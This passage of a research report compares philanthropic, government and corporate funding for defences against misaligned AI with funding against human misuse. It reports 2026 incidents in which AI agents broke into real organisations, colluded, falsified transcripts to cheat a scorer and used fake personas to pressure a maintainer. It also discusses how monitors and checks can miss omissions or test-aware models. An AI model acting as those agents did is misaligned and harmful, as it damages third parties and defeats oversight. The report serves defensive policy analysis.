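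Many participants thought that current capabilities would be insufficient and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that far. They wanted faster analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, infrastructure with secure communications and backups, and a plan prepared in advance. They believed the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities for such a plan. They formed these opinions in two-hour games in which RAND's designers chose how far the agents would spread, so the exercise can show what officials might lack in such a crisis but not how likely the crisis is.

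RAND started this research and paid for it with gifts and its own income. The donors included Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, and RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Philanthropists therefore do fund work on the subject, but here their money supported a research centre rather than a program to build defences.

#### Plans for an emergency

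In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), also at RAND, found no agreed list of warning signs and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Detection depends largely on AI developers' tests and monitoring, which may miss a model that behaves differently in use or a modified version of an openly available model.

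They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient. Yet even their containment recommendations mostly concern measures at or near the developer, such as preparing ways to contain a model and preventing theft of its files. Governments would share information and track computing resources, which could help find an AI elsewhere. The recommendations give much less guidance to, for example, a water company on what to do during an attack.

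Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University focuses on what happens after control is lost. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental incidents from those in which an AI works against people. A circuit breaker may be enough to end an accident, such as trading agents exhausting a market by reacting to one another too quickly. An AI that resists containment could adapt or hide, so authorities would need stronger measures, introduced in stages, and would have to remove the threat before restoring normal service.

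The most drastic of these measures could do enormous damage. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers behind the RAND exercise, assessed technical options that the United States could use alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach. He found serious limitations and risks in all of them. Gruetzemacher lists shutting down networks and power supplies as possible responses, but acknowledges that this could interrupt supply chains and life support.

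He therefore recommends two kinds of resilience. One preserves people's ability to regain control, for instance by giving energy systems physical switches that an AI can't override. The other helps society survive the response. If hospitals have generators and enough medicine, and food deliveries can continue without the internet, leaders may be more willing to order a shutdown before the danger grows.

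Some of this preparation is funded for other reasons. A government that buys hospital generators because of storms also makes an emergency shutdown less deadly, but a search for work on rogue AI would miss the purchase. Total spending on defences that would help in a rogue AI crisis is probably much larger than the portion motivated by that risk.

Gruetzemacher also expects resilience to deter a hostile AI, since an AI planning a takeover would have more reason to doubt its chances. Buterin made a similar argument about defences that could partly defeat an attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) is more sceptical and warns that an uncontrolled AI may not respond to sanctions, legal liability or military force. The two positions are compatible, because an AI might ignore a threat of punishment and still avoid a plan it expects to fail. This assumes that the AI plans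 ahead and values success enough to wait, which a reckless system might not do.

#### How empty is the third group?

Gruetzemacher concludes that very little work addresses an AI after it has left human control, though he cites more than a handful of papers, including response plans from RAND, Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, examines warning signs. Researchers have begun to plan for an escaped AI, but none of the programs described here has a dedicated budget for tools to find one, remove it from other people's computers or restore what it damaged.

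Gruetzemacher's paper dates from May 2026, two months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. That breach may have prompted new funding, and governments may also have classified projects. Identity credentials for AI agents are at most a partial exception, since an escaped agent could hide its identity or use a stolen one.

There is a strong argument for spending more on defence against misaligned AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a defence that could stop a superintelligent AI in the outside world would also stop one that obeyed a criminal, a hostile state or a company seeking power. Alignment doesn't protect against such misuse, because someone with access to an open model can remove its safeguards. ARIA lost confidence in its gatekeeper for a related reason.

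But such a defence may not be feasible. Participants in the RAND exercise doubted that they could regain control after the agents had spread, and Vermeer found no safe emergency option. These doubts apply mostly to the late stages of a crisis. A cloud company that detects one suspicious agent on one server has a much easier job, and funders could pay for such detection without assuming that anyone can defeat a superintelligence.

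## How many programs, and how much money, are aimed at misaligned AI?

Sixteen of the 25 programs in the table below protect people and institutions from harm done with or by AI. None of these is aimed mainly at misaligned AI, although the organisers of six mention it. The other nine programs work on AI systems themselves, and five of those are mainly about misalignment. The share of money that goes mainly to misaligned AI ranges from zero to 77%, depending on whether one counts alignment research as defence and how one classifies two funders, ARIA and Coefficient Giving.

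### Twenty-five programs

The table covers grants, prizes, contracts and credits. The OpenAI Foundation and AI Forge have several rows each because different parts of their work address different threats. The programs in the first 16 rows, ending with the OpenAI Foundation's work on young people, protect third parties. Those in the last nine, starting with the Challenge Fund, study, restrain or protect AI systems.

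| Program | Budget and period | Stated adversary | Assumed adversary | Tested adversary | Main label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balvi | No total; since 2021 | Airborne disease | None | None | Actor-agnostic |
| def/acc | No total | None | Not specified | Not specified | Unclear |
| Foresight security grants | $4.5–5.5m a year | Human attackers using AI; misaligned AI mentioned | Varies by project | None specified | Human misuse |
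| AI Cyber Challenge | $30.9m; 2023–25 | Human attackers, some using AI | None | None | Actor-agnostic |
| Project Glasswing and Defender Advantage Fund | $39m cash, $100m credits; 2026 | Human attackers using AI | None for repairs | AI models directed by staff | Actor-agnostic |
| OpenAI's cyber grants | No total; since 2023 | Human attackers | Human in several projects | Not specified | Human misuse (inferred) |
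| Daybreak | $1bn credits; 2026 | Human attackers using AI; misaligned AI mentioned | None for repairs | AI models directed by staff | Actor-agnostic |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £4m ($5.4m); since 2024 | Human misuse and AI failure; misaligned AI mentioned | None in most projects | None specified | Accident |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m ($79.1m); 2024–27 | Human attackers using AI; misaligned AI mentioned (main threat in 2024) | None for proofs | Human red team using AI | Actor-agnostic |
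| Scaling Trust | £49.8m ($66.7m); since 2026 | Other parties' agents; misaligned AI mentioned | None for cryptographic tools | AI agents that contestants direct | Actor-agnostic |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | Over $150m; 2026 so far | Human misuse; accident and misaligned AI mentioned | Human for customer checks, none for masks and air | Human groups, proposed | Human misuse |
| Johns Hopkins grant (Sentinel Bio) | $1.1m | None specified | Not specified | None | Unclear |
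| CEPI, vaccines | No total | Natural outbreaks | None | None | Actor-agnostic |
| OpenAI Foundation, biosecurity | $17.2m in named grants; 2026 | Human misuse; nature mentioned | None for detection, masks and air | Human red team, planned | Actor-agnostic |
| OpenAI Foundation, cybersecurity | No total; 2026 | Human misuse | Not specified | None specified | Human misuse (weak evidence) |
| OpenAI Foundation, young people | No total; 2026 | None | None | None | Accident |
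| Challenge Fund (AI Security Institute) | £5m ($6.7m); since 2025 | Human misuse; system failure mentioned | People who get around AI safeguards | None specified | Human misuse |
| OpenAI Foundation, model safety | No total; 2026 | Misaligned AI | The AI itself | None specified | Misaligned AI |
| Alignment Project | £27m ($36.2m); since 2025 | Misaligned AI | The AI itself | None specified | Misaligned AI |
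| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety | $351m in 2025, including security and training | Misaligned AI; human attackers mentioned | The AI itself | Models that a red team makes hostile | Misaligned AI |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m; since 2023 | Varies by project | Varies by project | Not specified | Unclear |
| AICRAFT | No total | Misaligned AI | The AI itself | None specified | Misaligned AI |
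| AI Forge, control | About $1.5m per award; since 2026 | Misaligned AI | The AI agent itself | Red teams, planned | Misaligned AI |
| AI Forge, interpretability | As above | None; failures of any cause | None | None specified | Accident |
| AI Forge, robustness | As above | Human and AI-driven attackers | Attackers who manipulate an AI system | Adaptive attacks, planned | Human misuse |

The $30.9 million for the AI Cyber Challenge is the $29.5 million in prizes that DARPA (2024) announced plus the $1.4 million it added later. The £5 million figure for the Challenge Fund comes from Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

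| Main label | Protects third parties | Works on AI systems | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actor-agnostic | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Human misuse | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Misaligned AI | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Accident | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Unclear | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 9 | 25 |

A few of the 16 are only loosely defensive technology. The Johns Hopkins grant, for example, pays for policy work. The count of zero would stay the same without them. It would also stay the same if the OpenAI Foundation and AI Forge were each counted as one program, which would cut the total to 20.

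### Adding up the money

British budgets are converted to dollars here at $1.34 to the pound. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) gives the two figures used to calculate that rate, putting OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project at $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million.

Nine of the 16 programs that protect third parties have a published cash figure. The total includes $5 million for Foresight, the midpoint of its annual range.

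| Main label | Sum in millions of dollars | Total | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Actor-agnostic | 30.9 (AI Cyber Challenge) + 39.0 (Anthropic) + 79.1 (Safeguarded AI) + 66.7 (Scaling Trust) + 17.2 (OpenAI Foundation) | 232.9 | 59% |
| Human misuse | 150.0 (Coefficient Giving) + 5.0 (Foresight) | 155.0 | 39% |
| Accident | 5.4 (Systemic Safety Grants) | 5.4 | 1% |
| Unclear | 1.1 (Johns Hopkins) | 1.1 | Under 1% |
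| Misaligned AI | None | 0 | 0% |
| Total | | 394.4 | |

The total combines budgets that cover different lengths of time, so it is not a year's spending. Foresight's figure covers one year, Coefficient's less than one and ARIA's more than three. On an annual basis, Coefficient would account for a larger share of the total and ARIA a smaller one.

No program is designed mainly around misaligned AI, but programs whose organisers mention it account for $306.2 million, or 78% of the total. Almost all of that belongs to ARIA and Coefficient. The share of money aimed at misaligned AI therefore depends on whether a mention is enough to count.

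### Which choices change the answer?

Each row of the next table shows the share under a different set of choices. Unless otherwise noted, the shares use Safeguarded AI's 2026 label and exclude company credits.

| What counts | Mainly for misaligned AI ($m) | Total ($m) | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Protection of third parties only | 0 | 394.4 | 0% |
| The same, with Safeguarded AI classed by its 2024 thesis | 79.1 | 394.4 | 20% |
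| The same, with company credits added | 79.1 | 1,494.4 | 5% |
| Work on AI systems included, with only two of Coefficient's grants | 266.2 | 677.3 | 39% |
| Work on AI systems included, with Coefficient's 2025 spending | 387.2 | 798.3 | 49% |
| Work on AI systems included, with Coefficient's 2026 forecast and ARIA's 2024 thesis | 1,115.3 | 1,447.3 | 77% |

Alignment research makes the largest difference, mainly because of one funder, Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and training in 2025, and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Some of that money has little to do with misalignment, such as the $68 million Epoch AI received to keep measuring AI progress. The 39% figure therefore includes only two grants that clearly concern misalignment: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment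 research organisation, and at least $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control.

A fifth of the strict total depends on which of ARIA's two theses is used to classify its £59 million program. When ARIA invited bids for the machine-learning award that it later cancelled, it described the program as a way to use advanced AI while its capabilities "remain contained". In 2026, Innovate UK Business Connect advertised the same £59 million as a boost to societal resilience. Even under the 2024 thesis, classing the program as defence against misaligned AI is generous if only protection of third parties counts, because Dalrymple treated defence against rogue AIs as "one eventual application" of the work. One could also split the budget, classing the £20 million cybersecurity call by the new thesis and the remaining £39 million by the old one. That would class $52.3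 million, or 13% of the strict total, as defence against misaligned AI.

Pledges are harder to count than credits. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide for grant seekers, cites a September report by Inside Philanthropy on the OpenAI Foundation. By then, the Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programs and paid out nearly $200 million. Its goal of $1 billion in a year counts approved grant agreements, whether or not the money has been paid out. The Foundation hasn't itemised its resilience grants, so anywhere from none to all of the roughly $113 million beyond the SecureBio grant could be for model safety. Including that money would change the 49% figure to between 42% and 55%, depending on the split.

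ARIA hasn't spent its whole budget either. Ammann wrote in May that the tooling work was fully funded but some of the money for applications had no recipient yet.

Finally, the shares depend on whether actor-agnostic work counts towards both threats or neither. If it counts towards both, 59% of the strict total goes to work that helps against misaligned AI and 98% to work that helps against human misuse. If it counts towards neither, the shares fall to zero and 39%. With the most generous choices throughout, 88% of the money in the table's last row would count towards misaligned AI, but that figure reflects what the defences might be useful for and is weak evidence of what funders intended.

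Two conclusions hold under all of these choices. Among programs that protect third parties, more money goes to those aimed mainly at human misuse than to those aimed mainly at misaligned AI. When alignment research is counted, at least three-quarters of the money aimed at misaligned AI pays for work on AI systems, and most of that money comes from Coefficient.

### Published breakdowns

Other published totals divide the money by field, so none of them gives a share for misaligned AI. Coefficient spent $351 million on AI and $65 million on biosecurity in 2025, so AI received 84% of the combined amount. In 2024 it spent $168 million and $30 million, almost the same split. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports a similar pattern at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the donors behind the RAND exercise. About $29 million of the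 fund's $34.33 million went to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity.

These shares are much higher than most of those in the table of choices because the AI category covers everything from jailbreak research to public education. It would include both a project to stop terrorists from misusing a chatbot and a project to detect a scheming model.

Manifund's table of AI safety funders totals about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice because a few of the funders give to one another. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an early estimate of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017. Coefficient accounts for $409 million, or 72%, of Manifund's 2025 total. Coefficient itself reports $351 million. Manifund's figure is higher because it combines two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic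 risks in general.

Manifund's main table also leaves out DARPA's prizes, ARIA's programs and the companies' cyber credits. The best-known accounts of AI safety funding therefore include little government and corporate security money. Announcements about cyber defence say little about alignment research, so the two kinds of source give very different impressions of which threat the money addresses.

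### What the count leaves out

Nearly all of these funders are American or British, and all publish in English. The Chinese government and the European Union may pay for large programs that would raise or lower the shares. The Astralis Foundation, which supports AI safety work in Europe and Asia, including China, planned to give about $100 million in 2026, according to Manifund. Jan Beckers, an investor in Berlin, committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund whose subjects include loss of control, cyberattack and biological weapons. Neither private funder has published enough for most of its money to be assigned to one threat.

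The totals also leave out classified work. Much of it probably concerns foreign states and criminals, so including it would lower the share for misaligned AI, though an intelligence agency could also be secretly preparing for an escaped AI. AI companies' own spending on alignment is missing as well, including the salaries of staff who work on it at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Counting that spending would raise the share.

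The totals exclude the British AI biosecurity laboratory because it is an institution, not a grant program. Including its £100 million of public money would raise the strict total to $528.4 million and reduce ARIA's share under the 2024 thesis from 20% to 15%.

### Why do funders plan for people?

Funders cite past attacks as a reason for their programs. DARPA pointed to "numerous attacks in recent years" on software behind banks, utilities and hospitals when it announced the results of its competition. ARIA (2026) supports its cybersecurity call with Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign that relied on AI, and with a security company's report that it had found 12 out of 12 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Funders worried about misaligned AI had no public incident on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in to cite until July 2026, after most of these programs had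 opened.

British ministers have also given a political reason. Opening the Systemic Safety Grants, Peter Kyle said his focus was on "speeding up the adoption of AI", which required public trust, according to the UK government. Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, said much the same about the Challenge Fund. Protection from fraudsters and faulty software plausibly fits this message better than protection from an AI that nobody controls, though this is an inference. A minister who funds the latter has to explain why the public should adopt the technology at all. But politics doesn't rule out such funding, since ARIA spends public money and named rogue AIs as a threat in 2024.

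Ease of testing is probably another reason to plan around human attackers, although DARPA doesn't give it as one. Organisers who plant software flaws know the right answers and can score every team, but a model that researchers have deliberately made misaligned may not resemble one that became misaligned unintentionally.

Loss of control is also hard to define, so an official who wants to launch a prize next year will find it much easier to write rules about software flaws. Apollo Research compared how researchers use the term in AI with related ideas in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, then proposed its own scale from "deviation" to "strict" loss of control. It hoped to make the concept practical enough for governments to start preparing.

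Legal duties are a weaker explanation. DARPA serves the US military, whose usual opponents are other states, and the British government gave the AI Security Institute a team to work on criminal misuse. These remits draw officials' attention to human threats. But no funder cites a law that required it to focus on them, and DARPA's work on AI Forge shows that a military agency can fund research on misalignment.

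Some funders may believe that the same defences will work against both human misuse and misaligned AI. Buterin says so explicitly. For DARPA, Anthropic and OpenAI, this is only an inference from the design of their repairs, which doesn't depend on who or what the attacker is.

### Is a low share a mistake?

Arguably, developers should deal with misalignment, and outside defenders are right to concentrate on human misuse. A developer can retrain a misaligned model, read its logs and shut it down. If it succeeds, it protects every hospital and water company at once, whereas outside defences must reach each one separately. The developer also caused the risk and has the most money to deal with it. Some developers, including OpenAI, already help pay for outside research through the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. On this view, the absence of funding for third-party protection is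 a sensible division of labour, and Coefficient's spending shows that philanthropists take the danger seriously.

The argument strongly supports spending more on AI systems than on outside defences, but it is a weaker reason to spend nothing on outside defences, because it relies on every developer succeeding, including careless ones and those in countries where these funders have little influence. The target of an attack may also be unable to fix the models responsible, as Hugging Face was when it could not retrain the OpenAI models that attacked it.

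Some funders already doubt that developers should check themselves. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a $5–20 million prize for starting inspections between rival AI companies. Inspectors would look for risks such as leaks from laboratories and models that could escape their test environments. The prize would still pay for work at the developer, before a model reaches anyone else.

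Trying an outside program would take little money from alignment research. One percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026 is $10 million, about twice what Foresight gives in a year.

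## Would defences built against people stop a misaligned AI?

Some defences built against people would also work against a misaligned AI. Fixing a software flaw, proving that code is secure or cleaning the air closes one route of attack to people and AIs alike. Identity checks and the threat of prison are much less likely to work on an AI. Until recently, arguments about this rested almost entirely on thought experiments. Then, between April and July 2026, AI agents in tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked real organisations that nobody had intended them to target. Human criminals could have used many of the same weaknesses just as well.

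### Six assumptions about human attackers

In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tells other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or that limited human attention will slow it down. Defences can also depend on other assumptions about people, mainly that attackers start outside the system, fear punishment, have an identity to check, need hands and materials, tire and run out of money, and don't control the defender's tools. A misaligned AI could violate any of these assumptions, but it would seldom violate all of them at once.

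A firewall protects a hospital from outsiders, but it does little against an AI that already manages the hospital's appointments, because the AI has a valid account and works behind the firewall. At a second hospital that doesn't use it, the same AI would be an outsider, and a firewall would help as much as it does against a criminal gang. People can be insiders too, and nuclear planners prepare for disloyal staff. But a company may well give one AI model access to every department, which it seldom gives to one employee.

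Prosecutors can't send a model to prison, and the threat of shutting down one copy may not deter it. The fullest outside account of the Hugging Face attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. It describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, so that other agents could learn from the result. The agents also expected an automated scorer to disqualify answers obtained improperly, but this led many of them to look for ways to deceive the scorer rather than stop cheating. Punishment can still influence the people who own and run an AI, which is why Buterin proposed legal liability.

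A strict identity check might stop an AI, since it has no passport. But it could act through the account of the person it works for, use a leaked password or invent an identity. Checks are harder to pass when they require payment or appearing in person. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an agent that tried to register an account and needed a phone number. It couldn't get one for free or raise the money to buy one. This delayed the agent but didn't stop it.

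Of the assumptions behind these defences, the need for physical labour and materials probably holds best today. It fails if an AI can trick a person into helping or control an automated laboratory, and Anthropic has begun to preview a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices in research laboratories and factories. An attack made entirely through software requires no physical labour.

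An AI attacker may never get tired, but it needs computing power, and whoever pays for that can switch it off unless it has found other computers to run on. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked through a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. Early on 12 July, many of the attacking agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and activity then fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down.

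Finally, defences built against people usually assume that the attacker doesn't operate them. This assumption may fail for a misaligned AI if the defender uses the same model to read security alerts or write patches. It still holds if the defender's tools are simple, or if they run on an AI that the attacker can't influence.

### How four defences compare

This table shows whether each defence depends on the assumption in the left-hand column. The last row gives the result for an AI with the same abilities as the human attacker it replaces.

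| Assumption about the attacker | Automated patching | Verified components | DNA-order screening | Indoor air cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts outside | Partly: a patch doesn't cancel valid access | Partly: a proof may trust whoever issues identities | Yes: an AI may already order for a laboratory or work for the supplier | No |
| Fears punishment | No | No | Partly: police can trace a named customer | No |
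| Has an identity to check | No | No | Yes for the customer check, no for the sequence check | No |
| Needs hands and materials | No | No | Yes: it has to obtain DNA | No |
| Tires and costs money | Partly: the patch has to arrive before the attack | No, for the proven property | Partly: staff have time to review only so many orders | No |
| Doesn't control the defender's tools | Yes, if an AI writes or installs the patches | Partly: a small checker limits the damage | Yes, if an AI screens the orders | No, for a simple fan and filter |
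| Does the protection carry over? | Whole for a repaired flaw, in part for the system | Whole for the proven property, not at all outside it | In part for the sequence check, hardly at all for the customer check | Whole, for airborne germs |

Air cleaning would work best against a misaligned AI because it doesn't depend on anything about the attacker. It could lose that advantage in a building where an AI runs the ventilation, so a fan with a wall switch may be safer than a more advanced one connected to the network.

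Verification is nearly as robust, but only for the property that someone chose to prove. ARIA gives the example of a proof that only authorised devices can join a private network, which holds against every outsider, human or AI. If a misaligned AI runs on an authorised laptop, the proof is still correct but gives no protection. An engineer who had listed that AI among the possible attackers might have proved a different property, such as a limit on what each laptop can reach. This is one practical reason to name misaligned AI in a threat model, even when the defence itself works the same way whoever the attacker is.

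Patching a flaw closes it to every attacker, human or AI, but AI models can now find flaws faster than many organisations can install repairs. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* says there were no reports of successful attacks. Taking a website offline also works against any attacker, but a hospital or a bank can't do it for long.

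DNA screening has the most mixed result of the four defences. The customer check fails when an AI orders through a laboratory whose purchasing it handles, but the sequence check still applies. Screening works because an attacker needs materials, so it should keep working as long as dangerous DNA remains hard to get from anyone who doesn't screen.

These comparisons assume attackers of equal ability. If the AI were far more capable, the question of who had the better tools, on which Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree, would matter more than any entry in the table.

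### When the defending AI is misaligned

The people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had to rely on one of the models involved in it. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of words long or close to it, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. This was too much for them to read in the six days they spent at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. Sol had also powered roughly 5% of the attacking agents, while the rest ran on an unreleased research model.

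Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues report that it made mistakes they didn't catch for some time, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't notice it lying, but they aren't confident they would have, and they worried that reading about agents who colluded might make Sol more likely to collude. They say a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

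Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders, and first tried leading commercial models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

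They didn't make that choice out of concern about misalignment, since they didn't yet know whose model had attacked them. It was still a good precaution, because a model from another developer, on machines the defender controls, is less likely to help the attacker. But it isn't fully independent of the attacking model, because developers train their models with similar methods on similar data, as Abram Demski pointed out in the debate about *AI 2027*.

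#### What independent checks can catch

Checking works best when an AI hands over something complete that a person or a simple program can test. A proof checker can reject a false proof, and a laboratory can run a second test on a sample an AI has flagged. Patches are harder to check. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, automatic checks let many faulty patches through, but human reviewers caught the faults. A misaligned AI that wrote bad patches would therefore have to get them past skilled people as well as software.

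Omissions are much harder to catch. Suppose a water company asks an AI to look for flaws in its control software, and the AI finds ten but reports nine. Engineers can confirm that all nine are real, so the AI will look reliable. They will learn about the tenth only if they search for themselves or ask a different AI. The company could also plant a few flaws, as DARPA's organisers did, and see how many the AI reports. That would expose an AI that is incompetent or hides flaws clumsily, but it might not expose one that recognises the planted flaws and reports them all. Models do reason about whether they are in a test, and in one of Anthropic's evaluations a model wrongly concluded that the real internet was a simulation.

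Early warning has the same weakness, so a laboratory concerned about this has to recheck some of the samples its AI classifies as harmless.

Checks also depend on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts while trying to deceive the scorer. The falsifications they found were small and obvious, but better ones would have been harder to find. A defender therefore needs records that the AI cannot alter. OpenAI recommends the same principle for security in general, with several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another, so that an intruder has to defeat all of them.

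The Hugging Face attack is not encouraging evidence for using a second AI to check the first. The agents came from two models and cooperated readily, often with no benefit to their own tasks. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases where an agent even considered alerting a person, and none did. In one notable exception to this cooperation, an agent asked the others for permission to email a real researcher, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating someone outside the test, and the first agent obeyed.

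But none of these agents was assigned to supervise the others. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on records of the attack and reports that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is better evidence about AI supervisors, but OpenAI was testing its own product on an attack it already understood, and the attackers weren't trying to fool that reviewer.

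Of the defensive programs, ARIA's cybersecurity call addresses the problem most directly, with its small proof checker. The companies' patching programs rely more on human maintainers. Coefficient Giving's control evaluations are also relevant, because a hospital that defends itself with an AI it can't fully trust is in much the same position as an AI developer.

### Three sets of incidents

| Incident | Kind of weakness | What detected or stopped it | Do the surveyed programs cover the weakness? |
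|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unknown software flaws and leaked credentials | Hugging Face's monitoring; staff closed the flaws and revoked credentials | Flaws: yes, through patching and verification. Credentials: only in part, through Daybreak |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's evaluations, from April 2026 | Weak passwords, services without a login, a common software flaw, misplaced trust in public code | Anthropic's review of old transcripts; a code registry's automatic security; one agent stopped on its own | Software flaw: yes. Passwords and settings: in part, through Daybreak. Trust in public code: barely |
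| AISI's 122 test runs, July 2026 | People's trust in strangers; a test with open internet access and no live supervision | A human maintainer refused the code; general security monitoring raised the alarm | Deception: no. Supervision of agents: yes, through research on AI control |

#### Hugging Face

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test that mistakenly included impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. This was an insider attack for OpenAI, but for Hugging Face it came from outside, like most others.

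Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI, which had developed the agents responsible. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, removed the intruders and published an account by 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, after an alert the day before. Its monitoring had also picked up suspicious activity from the same kind of test on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI could observe its agents far better than anyone else could, yet Hugging Face still needed its own detection, which is a problem for anyone who would leave misaligned AI entirely to developers.

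Ordinary precautions would have helped. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, but not its techniques. It recommends giving each account as few permissions as possible, replacing credentials often and watching for machine accounts that behave strangely. These precautions limit the harm from leaked credentials, which patching doesn't address.

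#### The organisations in Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Across six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a sealed environment, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet.

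This time the developer, Anthropic, noticed the incidents. It contacted two of the three organisations affected, and neither had detected anything, although the earliest incident dated from April. The models exploited no complex flaws. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. A teenager with some hacking experience might have managed the same, so these cases support basic security much more strongly than exotic defences against AI.

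A Claude model published malicious code in a public registry, where it was available for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. Fifteen real systems ran the code, including a scanner that a security company used to check such code for malware. The scanner became the way into the company, even though no AI had controlled it beforehand.

#### The UK institute's test runs

AISI used seven models in 122 runs to compare two simulated networks for testing AI hackers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

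In the worst case, an agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project and used fake personas to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Another person suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team then noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says the margin was narrow in several cases, because safety depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

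None of the surveyed programs protects a maintainer from this kind of pressure. DARPA's competition and ARIA's call both leave out deception, and OpenAI's Patch the Planet doesn't vet every stranger who offers a change. ARIA's approach could still help indirectly. If a project required a machine-checked proof with every change, code that broke a proven property would fail the check, even if many fake personas recommended it. The maintainer would only have to judge what the proof didn't cover.

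#### How far these cases can be generalised

The incidents support a fairly optimistic view of defences that don't depend on who the attacker is. Monitoring, repairs, new credentials and a sceptical maintainer all worked against AI agents, although nobody had designed them for that purpose. The assumptions about identity and punishment failed, as expected, and the agents were probably more persistent than human attackers would have been.

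But all of these agents were taking hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, so the cases can't show how often an AI would attack during ordinary work. OpenAI reports that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. The agents at Hugging Face often tried to get around automatic security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. A misaligned AI that did plan to hide from people would be a harder test of every defence in the table.

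### Misalignment or accident?

Nobody intended these attacks, so they weren't human misuse. OpenAI describes its case as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", while Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools).

Misaligned AI is the best label for the Hugging Face attack, although the agents were all working on tasks that people had set them, which seems to favour the accident label. The definition used here depends on whether an AI pursued ends that its developers and users didn't intend. The agents were mostly looking for information that would help them cheat the scorer, and no one at OpenAI intended that. Many also recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were already taking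 part, and concluded: "We should continue." The agents also adapted to the security checks they met, as an adversary would.

An AI doesn't need a grand ambition of its own to pursue something its developers didn't want, or to resist the people who try to stop it. A reader of an essay by one of the investigators objects to calling the agents' behaviour "rogue agency", because the system may simply have been trying very hard to finish its task, and hiding information became useful along the way. That explanation may well be right, but it makes little difference to whether the label applies.

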